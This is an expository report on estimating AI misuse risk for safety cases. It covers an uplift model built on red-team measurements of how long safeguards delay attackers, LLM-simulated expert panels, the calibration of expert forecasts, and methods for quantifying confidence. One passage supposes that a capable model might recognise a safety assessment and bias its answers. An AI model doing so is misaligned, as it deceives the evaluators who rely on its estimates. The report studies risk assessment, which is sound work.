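The uplift model in the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes safeguards. It averages an attacker's chance of success across people who are willing to keep trying for different lengths of time. To find that chance for an assistant with safeguards, the developer has to convert the red team's results into units of time.

Threat experts first write requests that represent the help a novice would want, and the red team tries to get them answered. Partial answers count less than full ones. The developer adds time for account bans, which it tests separately, to each member's record of successes over time. It then combines the records and extends the trend beyond the test period. This produces E(r), the extra time a person needs to get r requests answered.

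Let Q be the number of requests a novice would make per day if there were no safeguards. Making r requests would then take r/Q days. With safeguards it takes r/Q + E(r) days, and Clymer and colleagues assume that the person ends up with the same chance of success:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

A novice who needs 300 requests and makes 10 a day, for example, would take 30 days. If the safeguards add 90 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success after 120 days. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by delaying people, some of whom give up before they finish.

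Only one of the inputs comes directly from measurement.

| Input | Where it comes from | Measured or judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Survey of threat experts | Judged |
| Damage from a success | Survey of threat experts | Judged |
| How long people keep trying | Survey of threat experts | Judged |
| Chance of success without AI | Survey of threat experts | Judged |
| Chance of success with an unprotected assistant | Threat experts who have seen the capability tests | Judged, with test results as evidence |
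| Requests per day (Q) | Threat experts who have seen the capability tests | Judged, with test results as evidence |
| Extra time to get past safeguards (E) | Red team | Measured, then adjusted and extended |

The developer must combine the measured input with a judged one to estimate the risk. In the invented example from earlier, 20 people a year attempt a serious misuse, and b is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop one of them. Suppose the red team finds that the safeguards add 90 days of work. Then b is the share of people who would do that extra work. If threat experts put b at 5%, there are 0.05 added events a year, which is within the limit of 0.1, but if they put it at 15%, there are 0.15 and the case fails. More red-teaming would not show which share is right.

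The model also makes several simplifying assumptions, including that AI affects the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say that all of them can be made conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk. They also warn that overly conservative evaluations may end up "crying wolf". If experts double each of three inputs to be safe, and the inputs are then multiplied together, the result is eight times what their best guesses would give. A reader therefore needs to know which inputs are best guesses and which include a safety margin.

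The published equations also appear to contain a mistake. The formula for the risk without any assistant uses the success curve for an unprotected assistant. Anyone who applied it literally would be comparing a safeguarded assistant with a more dangerous one instead of with no assistant, and would find that the safeguarded assistant adds no risk or even reduces it. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear, but a reviewer can find the mistake only because the formula was published.

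### Language models as stand-in experts

SaferAI's nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, and the human panel covered only one scenario. For the rest, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues checked this approach in several ways. They report that the language model could distinguish hard benchmark tasks from easy ones and generally gave higher risk estimates for more capable AI. Its estimates also moved in sensible directions when the team changed the attacker's skill or the strength of the defence, and they were close to those of one of two groups of human experts. Passing these checks is a reasonable minimum requirement, but none of them compared an estimate with what happened in real attacks.

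SaferAI also compared the language model stand-ins with its nine human experts on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, the two sets of estimates differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities, the model's figures were up to 70% lower, and such differences compound when the quantities are multiplied. If the model's figures for the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower than the experts', its total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027 of theirs, or about 37 times smaller. The actual gap was smaller than this worst case, but the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in places more than ten times larger than the model's. Nobody knows which set is closer to the truth. If the experts are right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios may understate the risk.

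An earlier experiment, in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, automated the whole Delphi procedure. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played roles such as macroeconomist and technology futurist and answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. They answered each question in up to five rounds, received a summary of the previous answers before each new round, and stopped early if they largely agreed. All the questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the experiment.

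The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened, even though the humans had more recent information. But the panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but would not separate likely events from unlikely ones. The questions were also very different from those in a safety case, such as whether executives would take a model offline within a day of learning that it was unsafe.

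The way the experiment combined the answers is also questionable. It gave more weight to the simulated experts whose answers varied least between rounds, on the grounds that they were more stable. An expert who ignored everyone else's arguments would therefore get more weight than one who had learned something from them.

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more demanding set of tests. They hid one AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave a panel of five simulated experts the remaining scores, and asked for the missing one. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.98 on three benchmarks, where 1 is perfect. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. Fritz also worked on SaferAI's cyber study.

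Most of this accuracy came from knowing the systems' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both the systems and the benchmarks, the correlation on two of the benchmarks fell below zero. The panellists presumably knew from their training, or could infer, which systems were generally stronger. That knowledge is little help in estimating how many criminals will attempt an attack. The panellists also judged their own uncertainty poorly. The ranges they considered plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

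Lorenz and Fritz then repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, an earlier SaferAI study, two panels had estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware successfully with AI help. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed on average by 5 points from those of the panel that gave higher figures, and so by at least 11 points from the other panel's. Agreement with human experts is weak evidence of accuracy when the experts disagree this much.

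When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, the simulated experts gave strangely low figures for the size of a ransom. According to the briefing, 30% of victims pay, and the average payment is $550,000. The simulated experts' written reasoning showed that most of them had multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the question was about the amount when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the human median.

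Reconvening a human panel to fix one question would be slow and expensive, so this is an advantage. But they investigated the wording because the answers differed from the human ones. A misreading that brought the two sets of answers closer together would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic's follow-ups with its survey respondents had the same weakness.

### Why repeatable answers can still be wrong

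*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* presents reproducibility as a major benefit of simulated experts. An auditor with the same model, instructions and settings can rerun a panel and check that the developer reported it honestly. This check is useful, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because a biased model can repeat the same error on every run.

Adding more simulated experts doesn't solve the problem, because they run on the same model and share many of its errors. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that different personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average in the first round, while the same persona running on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw a summary of one another's views, with no new evidence, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still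 4.4.

A standard formula shows how much shared error matters. If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.9, an invented but plausible figure for copies of one model. Fifty experts are then worth about 1.1 independent ones, and five are worth almost exactly the same. A developer that reports the narrow spread of 50 answers as its uncertainty would be badly overstating what it knows. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at disagreement between different models instead. Even that may be too small, since companies train their models on much of the same text.

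Using a language model to estimate risk raises a further difficulty when the system being assessed is also a language model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls this "epistemic circularity", because the estimator is built in much the same way as the system it assesses. Both may have the same blind spots, and a more capable model might recognise that it is taking part in a safety assessment and bias its answers. Using another company's model would reduce this danger somewhat. The paper adds that policymakers may not accept a language model's estimates even when they are as good as a person's.

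### What researchers still disagree about

Jackson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. Several of them work at SaferAI, so the criticisms of its approach come partly from people who helped develop it.

The participants did not settle who should provide the estimates. People who understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity are rare. Good general forecasters are easier to find and do as well as specialists in some tasks, but it is unclear whether they can judge how much a particular AI capability would help with one technical step of an attack. Some participants distrusted simulated experts because little evidence supports them, while many wanted to find out whether they could work, since human panels are slow and costly. Jackson and colleagues add that researchers rely on expert judgment partly because existing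 tests don't measure what risk models need, so better tests would reduce that reliance.

There is also disagreement about how detailed a model should be. Increasing the number of factors from five to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from 10 to 45. Most modellers assume that the factors are independent, but this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Estimating all the relationships would require many more judgments, each with its own uncertainty. Some participants therefore preferred simpler models, or several different models whose results could be compared.

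Participants also pointed out that any list of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so adding up their risks may give a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but it can't show that the total is below a limit, as a safety case must.

Validation is harder still, because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. An insurer, by contrast, can compare its flood model with records of past floods. SaferAI has not yet tested even its cybercrime models against real incidents. Such tests may get harder, because once most attackers use AI routinely, there will be no recent record of what they could do without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could run a trial in which only some novices have access to an AI system, then compare the difference in results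 with the experts' estimate for that step. Such a trial can correct one factor in the model, but it can't show how many people would attempt an attack.

Workshop participants agreed more about keeping track of assumptions. Jackson and colleagues propose that the people who maintain a model record the assumptions behind each number, along with the evidence and their confidence in it. They could then see which numbers to revisit when a much more capable AI system comes out or investigators document a new type of attack. Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought it should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. SaferAI, for instance, assumes in its ransomware estimates that companies' defences stay the same while attackers' AI improves. If small companies began using AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, the estimates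 would be out of date even if no yearly review was due.

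## How accurate are expert probabilities?

SaferAI's estimates have not yet been tested, but experts in other fields and people forecasting the progress and effects of AI have answered hundreds of questions whose answers later became known. Their accuracy gives a rough idea of how far to trust the numbers in a safety case.

### Measuring accuracy

One outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If an expert gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, it may have been the one case in five. Analysts therefore score many answers together for calibration (whether events happen as often as stated) and informativeness (how well the answers separate likely events from unlikely ones, or how narrow the ranges given for quantities are).

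The Brier score reflects both. It is the average of (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, and eight of the events happen.

| Forecaster | Forecast for ten events, of which 7 happened | Forecast for the other ten, of which 1 happened | Brier score |
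|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |
| Ben | 70% | 10% | 0.15 |
| Carla | 95% | 1% | 0.185 |

Ana and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are far more useful. Carla separates the events as well as Ben does, but she is overconfident. Events she called 1% likely happened 10% of the time. A safety regulator should fear this error most, but a Brier score alone would not reveal it, and Carla's score is still better than Ana's.

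The Brier score is common in studies of forecasting. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used it on 464 Metaculus questions and found that the best language models of the time scored better than the Metaculus crowd but worse than a group of expert forecasters. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, warn against adding up such scores to judge an expert. For example, someone who gives 50% for every toss of an unfamiliar coin scores 0.25 per toss whether 50 of 100 tosses come up heads or all 100 do, so the total doesn't show whether 50% was accurate.

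### Cooke's classical model

In the 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different way of scoring experts, which he calls the classical model. The analyst mixes the questions that matter with seed questions from the experts' field. The experts do not know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or will soon learn them. In a study of food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

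For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The analyst then calculates how likely the expert's record on the seed questions would be if the ranges were that reliable. With ten questions, about one answer should fall outside its range. A well-calibrated expert would miss four or more only about 1.3% of the time, so four misses suggest that the expert is poorly calibrated. The actual score also depends on how many answers fall above and below the medians. The analyst separately scores how informative the ranges are, compared with a spread-out background distribution.

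An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. Suppose one expert scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information, and another scores 0.001 and 3. Their products are 0.5 and 0.003, so the second expert has almost no influence despite giving narrower ranges. In practice, calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because calibration scores in a panel often differ by a factor of thousands while information scores differ much less.

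Finally, the analyst averages the experts' whole distributions using these weights. Averaging the ends of their ranges is easier but can produce a range that no expert believes. For example, if one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the ends with equal weights gives 5 to 6.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. The experts were professionals answering questions about their own subjects, and governments and other organisations had paid for the studies.

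### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Weights will look good on the questions used to set them, so a fair test needs other questions. The questions that matter rarely get answers, so researchers split the seed questions, setting the weights on one part and testing the combined forecast on the rest. Colson and Cooke used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. In the later set of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42.

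Critics had found results less favourable to performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen first raised the problem of testing on fresh questions, and found that performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended their analysis to 40.

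Colson and Cooke reply that these critics removed one question at a time, which is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and equal numbers of heads and tails have come up. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. The analyst then tests that forecast on the removed tail. Colson and Cooke also point out that some of Lin and Cheng's scores differ greatly from those in the original studies.

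Another possibility is that some experts were lucky with the seed questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Chance alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

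The evidence favours performance weights, though Cooke devised the method and co-wrote both of these studies. On fresh questions, performance weights did better overall because they gave much narrower ranges. Their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average. A regulator worried about understated risk may not want to give up any calibration for narrower ranges, and could reasonably ask for the results under both weightings. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* leaves the weighting of experts to future work.

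### Forecasts about AI and biological risk

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Both groups estimated the chance that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000.

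The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put this at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in virology experiments. It was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and 0.4% if safeguards were also in place.

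If these estimates are right, the safeguards would remove almost 90% of the added risk (from 0.95 percentage points above the baseline to 0.1). But the safeguards included a legal requirement for makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, as well as AI companies' protections against jailbreaks. A developer that cited the 90% in its own safety case would be taking credit for a law it does not control.

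Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts' probabilities were at least consistent with their mistake. Anyone who gives an event a 0.3% chance overall, and a 1.5% chance if some condition holds, must think the condition at most 20% likely, because

0.015 × 0.2 = 0.003.

The condition had been met, so the first panel's estimates implied a risk nearer 1.5%. But a new panel that the institute surveyed later in 2025 again gave a median of 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of the outbreak. The panels contained different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Passing the test may have meant less than the first panel had supposed. Either way, once a model has passed a test, a developer should not rely on an old estimate of what the risk would be if it passed.

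The second panel also predicted the results of a trial of practical laboratory skills, as Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025, a few of which lacked their usual biosecurity safeguards.

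| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Novices who completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. Virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were the furthest off, but there were only 17 of them, so the difference between the groups could be noise. AI passed a written virology test sooner than people expected, but it helped novices in the lab less than they expected. A safety case that infers uplift from a test score depends on both judgments. The trial is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, and respondents expected success rates with AI to rise in later trials.

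### Other forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on other resolved questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts gave them 24.6%. For an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

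Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. The group's median forecast was considerably more accurate, but it did not beat extending the current trend.

Recent forecasts have not been much more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys several hundred experts and superforecasters. In April and May 2026 it asked about the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long they take human experts. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, while the survey was still open, METR measured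 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. But forecasters have also overestimated progress. Epoch AI's review of predictions of AI progress in 2025 says that forecasters as a whole overshot.

Some forecasts are hard to score even after the event. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2027, and 20% by 2030. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. But the question counted a problem as solved only once the Clay Mathematics Institute recognized the solution, which takes at least two years from publication, so the correct answer for 2027 may still be "no".

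This rule affected the forecasts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave 2% for 2027, mainly because of the waiting period, and 40% for 2030. Someone who overlooked the rule was answering a different question. There is also some doubt about what counts as the problem. Scientific American reports that the agents solved it as written, but not in the form many experts had imagined. A threshold in a safety policy can cause the same trouble if nobody has decided in advance what counts as crossing it.

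### METR's trial of working speed

People can also misjudge an AI system they use every day. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report METR's randomised trial with 16 software developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. They measured

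S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1,

after adjusting for how hard the tasks were.

Developers predicted that AI would reduce their time on tasks by 24%, and after finishing they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Outside experts with no stake in the projects were further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Both groups were wrong about the direction of the effect, the developers even after doing the work. This is one reason METR is sceptical of the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6.

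The 19% figure is now out of date. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason.

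Developers seem to have some idea of which tasks AI speeds up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the experiment's data and estimated a 12% speedup on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. If this result holds up, experts may be better at ranking effects than at estimating their size, but a safety case with a numerical limit needs the size.

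### Sources of error, and what reduces them

The evidence is strongest for overconfidence, since most experts in Cooke's archive gave ranges that were too narrow or otherwise badly calibrated. Analysts can detect it with seed questions and then give the worst-calibrated experts less weight. The evidence that training helps is weaker. In the survey of technical workers mentioned earlier, METR's own staff reported smaller gains from AI than any other group (METR, 2026). METR suspects, without much confidence, that its staff had learned from the earlier trial how easily people overestimate these gains. They might equally have overcorrected, or AI might help less with their work.

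Anchoring means staying too close to a number that one has seen or thought of first. LEAP's question about driverless taxis included their share of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, which was 0.27%. Mayland assumed that the share would roughly double each year and predicted 2.2% for 2027, while the median expert said 7.3%. Starting from a past figure is often sensible, as the success of simple trend rules shows, so neither forecast proves that anyone was anchored. An organiser could test for anchoring by giving half of a panel a different starting figure, or none. Under the IDEA protocol, experts answer privately in the first round, which prevents them from anchoring on one another. In the wet-lab study, forecasts of outbreak risk became much more similar after respondents had seen both the trial's results and each other's answers, and Parry and colleagues could not separate the two influences.

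Very small probabilities are difficult both to judge and to score. In the wet-lab study, the middle half of respondents gave the outbreak a probability between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. The Brier score hardly punishes errors on this scale. If an event's true probability is q and a forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

An expert who says 1 in 100 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000 overstates the risk tenfold, but the error adds only 0.000081 to their expected Brier score. An analyst would need to see about 300 comparable cases without an event before seriously doubting the 1 in 100 figure. Splitting a rare event into more likely steps, as SaferAI does, makes each step easier to check.

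An employer's interest in the answer may also cause errors. Staff may feel the pressure that METR warned of in Anthropic's survey, and they may also share their colleagues' optimism. None of these studies isolates the employer's effect. Outside experts would be free of the pressure, but METR's trial shows that they can share the optimism. Asking staff and outsiders the same question, with the same evidence, would at least show whether staff gave more reassuring answers.

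Better question design has clearer benefits. Respondents in METR's survey said that AI made them three times as fast at the median, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress, so answers about speed alone would probably overstate AI's effect on that progress. Asking for ranges also helps. In Cooke's archive, averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as taking the median of their combined distributions. On the salmonella question, the average of the medians was 533, while the combined distributions had medians close to the true answer of 200.

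### What an auditor can test in advance

Before a developer relies on a panel, an auditor can give its members seed questions. For AI, the auditor might ask for the results of an unpublished capability test, or how many hours a red team needed to break an earlier model's safeguards. Ten or more questions are enough to expose serious overconfidence, but the weights given to experts based on their answers may be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, eight of the 20 experts received some weight in at least one split of the seed questions, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which questions the analyst included. An auditor should therefore recalculate the result with some of the questions left out.

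Consistency is easier to check than accuracy. An auditor can test whether each expert's conditional and overall probabilities fit together, as in the epidemic example, or ask for the same quantity in two ways. Contradictions are a reason to doubt the answers, though answers without any can still be wrong. METR discarded only 3% of its survey responses for poor quality. Seven of the remaining respondents reported at least tenfold gains on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

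Past forecasts are useful if the developer recorded them before learning the results. An auditor could compare what staff expected of the last three models with what testers found, and see whether the errors were mostly in the same direction. But a good record on short-term questions does not show whose forecast of a catastrophe to believe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

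Comparing forecasts with outcomes cannot settle the probability of something that has never happened. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert in LEAP's ninth survey gave a 0.08% chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress was slow, and 1% if it was rapid. If no such catastrophe happens by 2030, both figures will seem equally accurate.

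Estimates for even much more likely harms take too long to check. In the invented example, the two estimates of how often safeguards fail led to 0.05 and 0.15 added events a year, one below the limit and the other above it. If events occur independently, the chance of a year without one is about 95% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher, so the regulator would learn very little from a first year without an event. At the higher rate, there would still be a 22% chance of ten years without an event, and the developer will have replaced the model long before then.

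## Should a safety case state its confidence as a number?

A safety case can contain two probabilities that are easy to confuse. One is part of the claim, as in "the chance of a serious added misuse event this year is below 10%". The other is the developer's confidence that the argument for this claim is sound. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares this confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If the forecaster predicts sun tomorrow and such forecasts are right 19 times in 20, that 95% measures how reliable the forecasts are, whether or not tomorrow is sunny.

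Developers can be more confident in a safety claim if the claim allows a higher probability of harm. They will struggle to be confident that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but may be much more confident that the chance of damage above some stated sum is at most 2%. A reader who sees only "95% safe" can't tell whether 95% is the developer's confidence in the claim or the probability, stated in the claim, that no harm occurs.

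Both matter to the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine them in one formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

P is the confidence that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. In the invented example, the developer argues that the risk is 0.05 added events a year. If the argument is wrong, the safeguards might stop nobody, and the risk would be one added event a year. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is 0.0975, just inside the limit of 0.1. With 90% confidence it is 0.145, and the case fails. At 90%, even if the developer argued for zero risk, the total would still be 0.1. A stronger claim therefore can't make up for much doubt about the argument.

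### How small doubts add up

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* works through a small part of a hypothetical case, the claim that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, and staff must revise the safety case within the next five and shut the system down within one more. Each step needs a piece of evidence and an assumption that the evidence applies, for example that a drill resembled a real emergency. The argument also assumes that no time is lost between steps, which brings the total to seven components.

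If the seven are independent, the confidence in the claim is their product. For 95% overall, with the same confidence p in each,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

The other rule adds up doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The overall doubt can't be greater than the sum of the seven separate doubts, so the confidence is at least 1 − 7(1 − p), or 7p − 6. Setting this to 95% gives

7p − 6 = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.993.

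Both rules assume that the claim follows if all seven components hold, and give no credit if any fails. The paper describes both as assuming independence, but only the product rule does. The sum-of-doubts rule does not need independence because the chance that at least one component fails is never more than the sum of the separate chances, however closely the failures are related. The rules nearly agree when the doubts are small and diverge when they are large. With the paper's illustrative figures, which include 60% confidence in the evidence on monitoring, the product rule gives about 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts rule gives zero.

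An expert who is right 99.3% of the time makes one mistake in about 140 judgments. Demonstrating that accuracy at the 95% confidence level would take more than 400 judgments without an error. Most of the experts in Cooke's archive could not give well-calibrated 90% ranges, so a developer who writes "99.3%" beside a claim about staff behaviour in an emergency is probably guessing. Seven components are also only part of a safety case, and a case with 100 components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

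Under both rules, a developer can raise the calculated confidence by leaving out a doubtful assumption. Anthropic's February argument omitted the claim that its classifiers were running on all traffic. Adding that claim would have improved the argument but lowered any confidence calculated this way. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases, lets assessors adjust the result by hand to allow for this, but these adjustments are also subjective.

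### Several arguments for one claim

Confidence can rise when separate arguments support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of software that must contain no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, so the combined confidence is 99.5%.

Using multiple independent arguments would make the seven-component target much easier to reach. If each argument has seven components, 95% overall confidence requires about 96.4% confidence in each component with two arguments, and about 93.6% with three.

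Independence is hard to establish, though, particularly when the same team or monitoring system supports both arguments. If two arguments each give 49% confidence, the combined figure could range from 49%, if they address exactly the same concerns, to 98%, if they address entirely different ones. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the confidence that the arguments are independent. In the software example, 90% confidence in independence lowers the total from 99.5% to 89.5%, less than testing achieved alone. That seems too harsh if independence is the only doubt, because testing would still give 95% even if the second method added nothing. Weighting the 99.5% and 95% figures by 90% and 10% gives about 99%.

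Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product and sum-of-doubts rules for general use, because these rules give very low results and mostly leave out how the parts of the argument are related. They now choose a rule for each step. They still use the product for the seven-day example, since each step depends on the one before and the estimates already allow for that. The choice of rule greatly affects the result. The table shows their results for three subclaims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

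| How the subclaims are related | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and nothing is known about dependence | 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each builds on the one before (the later two become 89% and 95% likely once the earlier ones hold) | 76% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the danger | 85% |
| The best-supported one covers everything the others cover | 90% |
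| Each is an independent argument for the whole claim | 99.7% |

A developer that reports only the final percentage has therefore left out one of the most important judgments behind it.

### The case against numbers

The most thorough criticism comes from two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), who examined twelve techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the answer still made sense. They found implausible results for nine of the techniques and had no suitable worked example for the other three.

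One of their arguments covered 21 hazards, and the technique scored the support for the main safety claim at 0.80 out of 1. When they replaced good evidence about one hazard with mostly unfavourable evidence, the score fell only to 0.77, because the good evidence about the other hazards hid the problem. When they then described 19 of the well-supported hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score dropped to 0.08. A developer could pass or fail depending on how its staff divided up the list of hazards.

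Another technique gave too little weight to missing hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, the confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete should be less confident than that. This is a serious weakness for AI, where unlisted pathways to harm may be the largest source of doubt.

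They also found no trustworthy source for the numbers these techniques require, and little guidance on how to use the results. Without a decision rule, 80% confidence might be ample or far too little. People can nevertheless be more impressed by a precise figure than its evidence justifies. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour numbers in some roles, cite the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where managers relied on quantitative risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. Practitioners tend to be sceptical as well. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites a set of interviews in which 13 of 19 interviewees had a negative view of quantitative confidence methods and one had a positive view.

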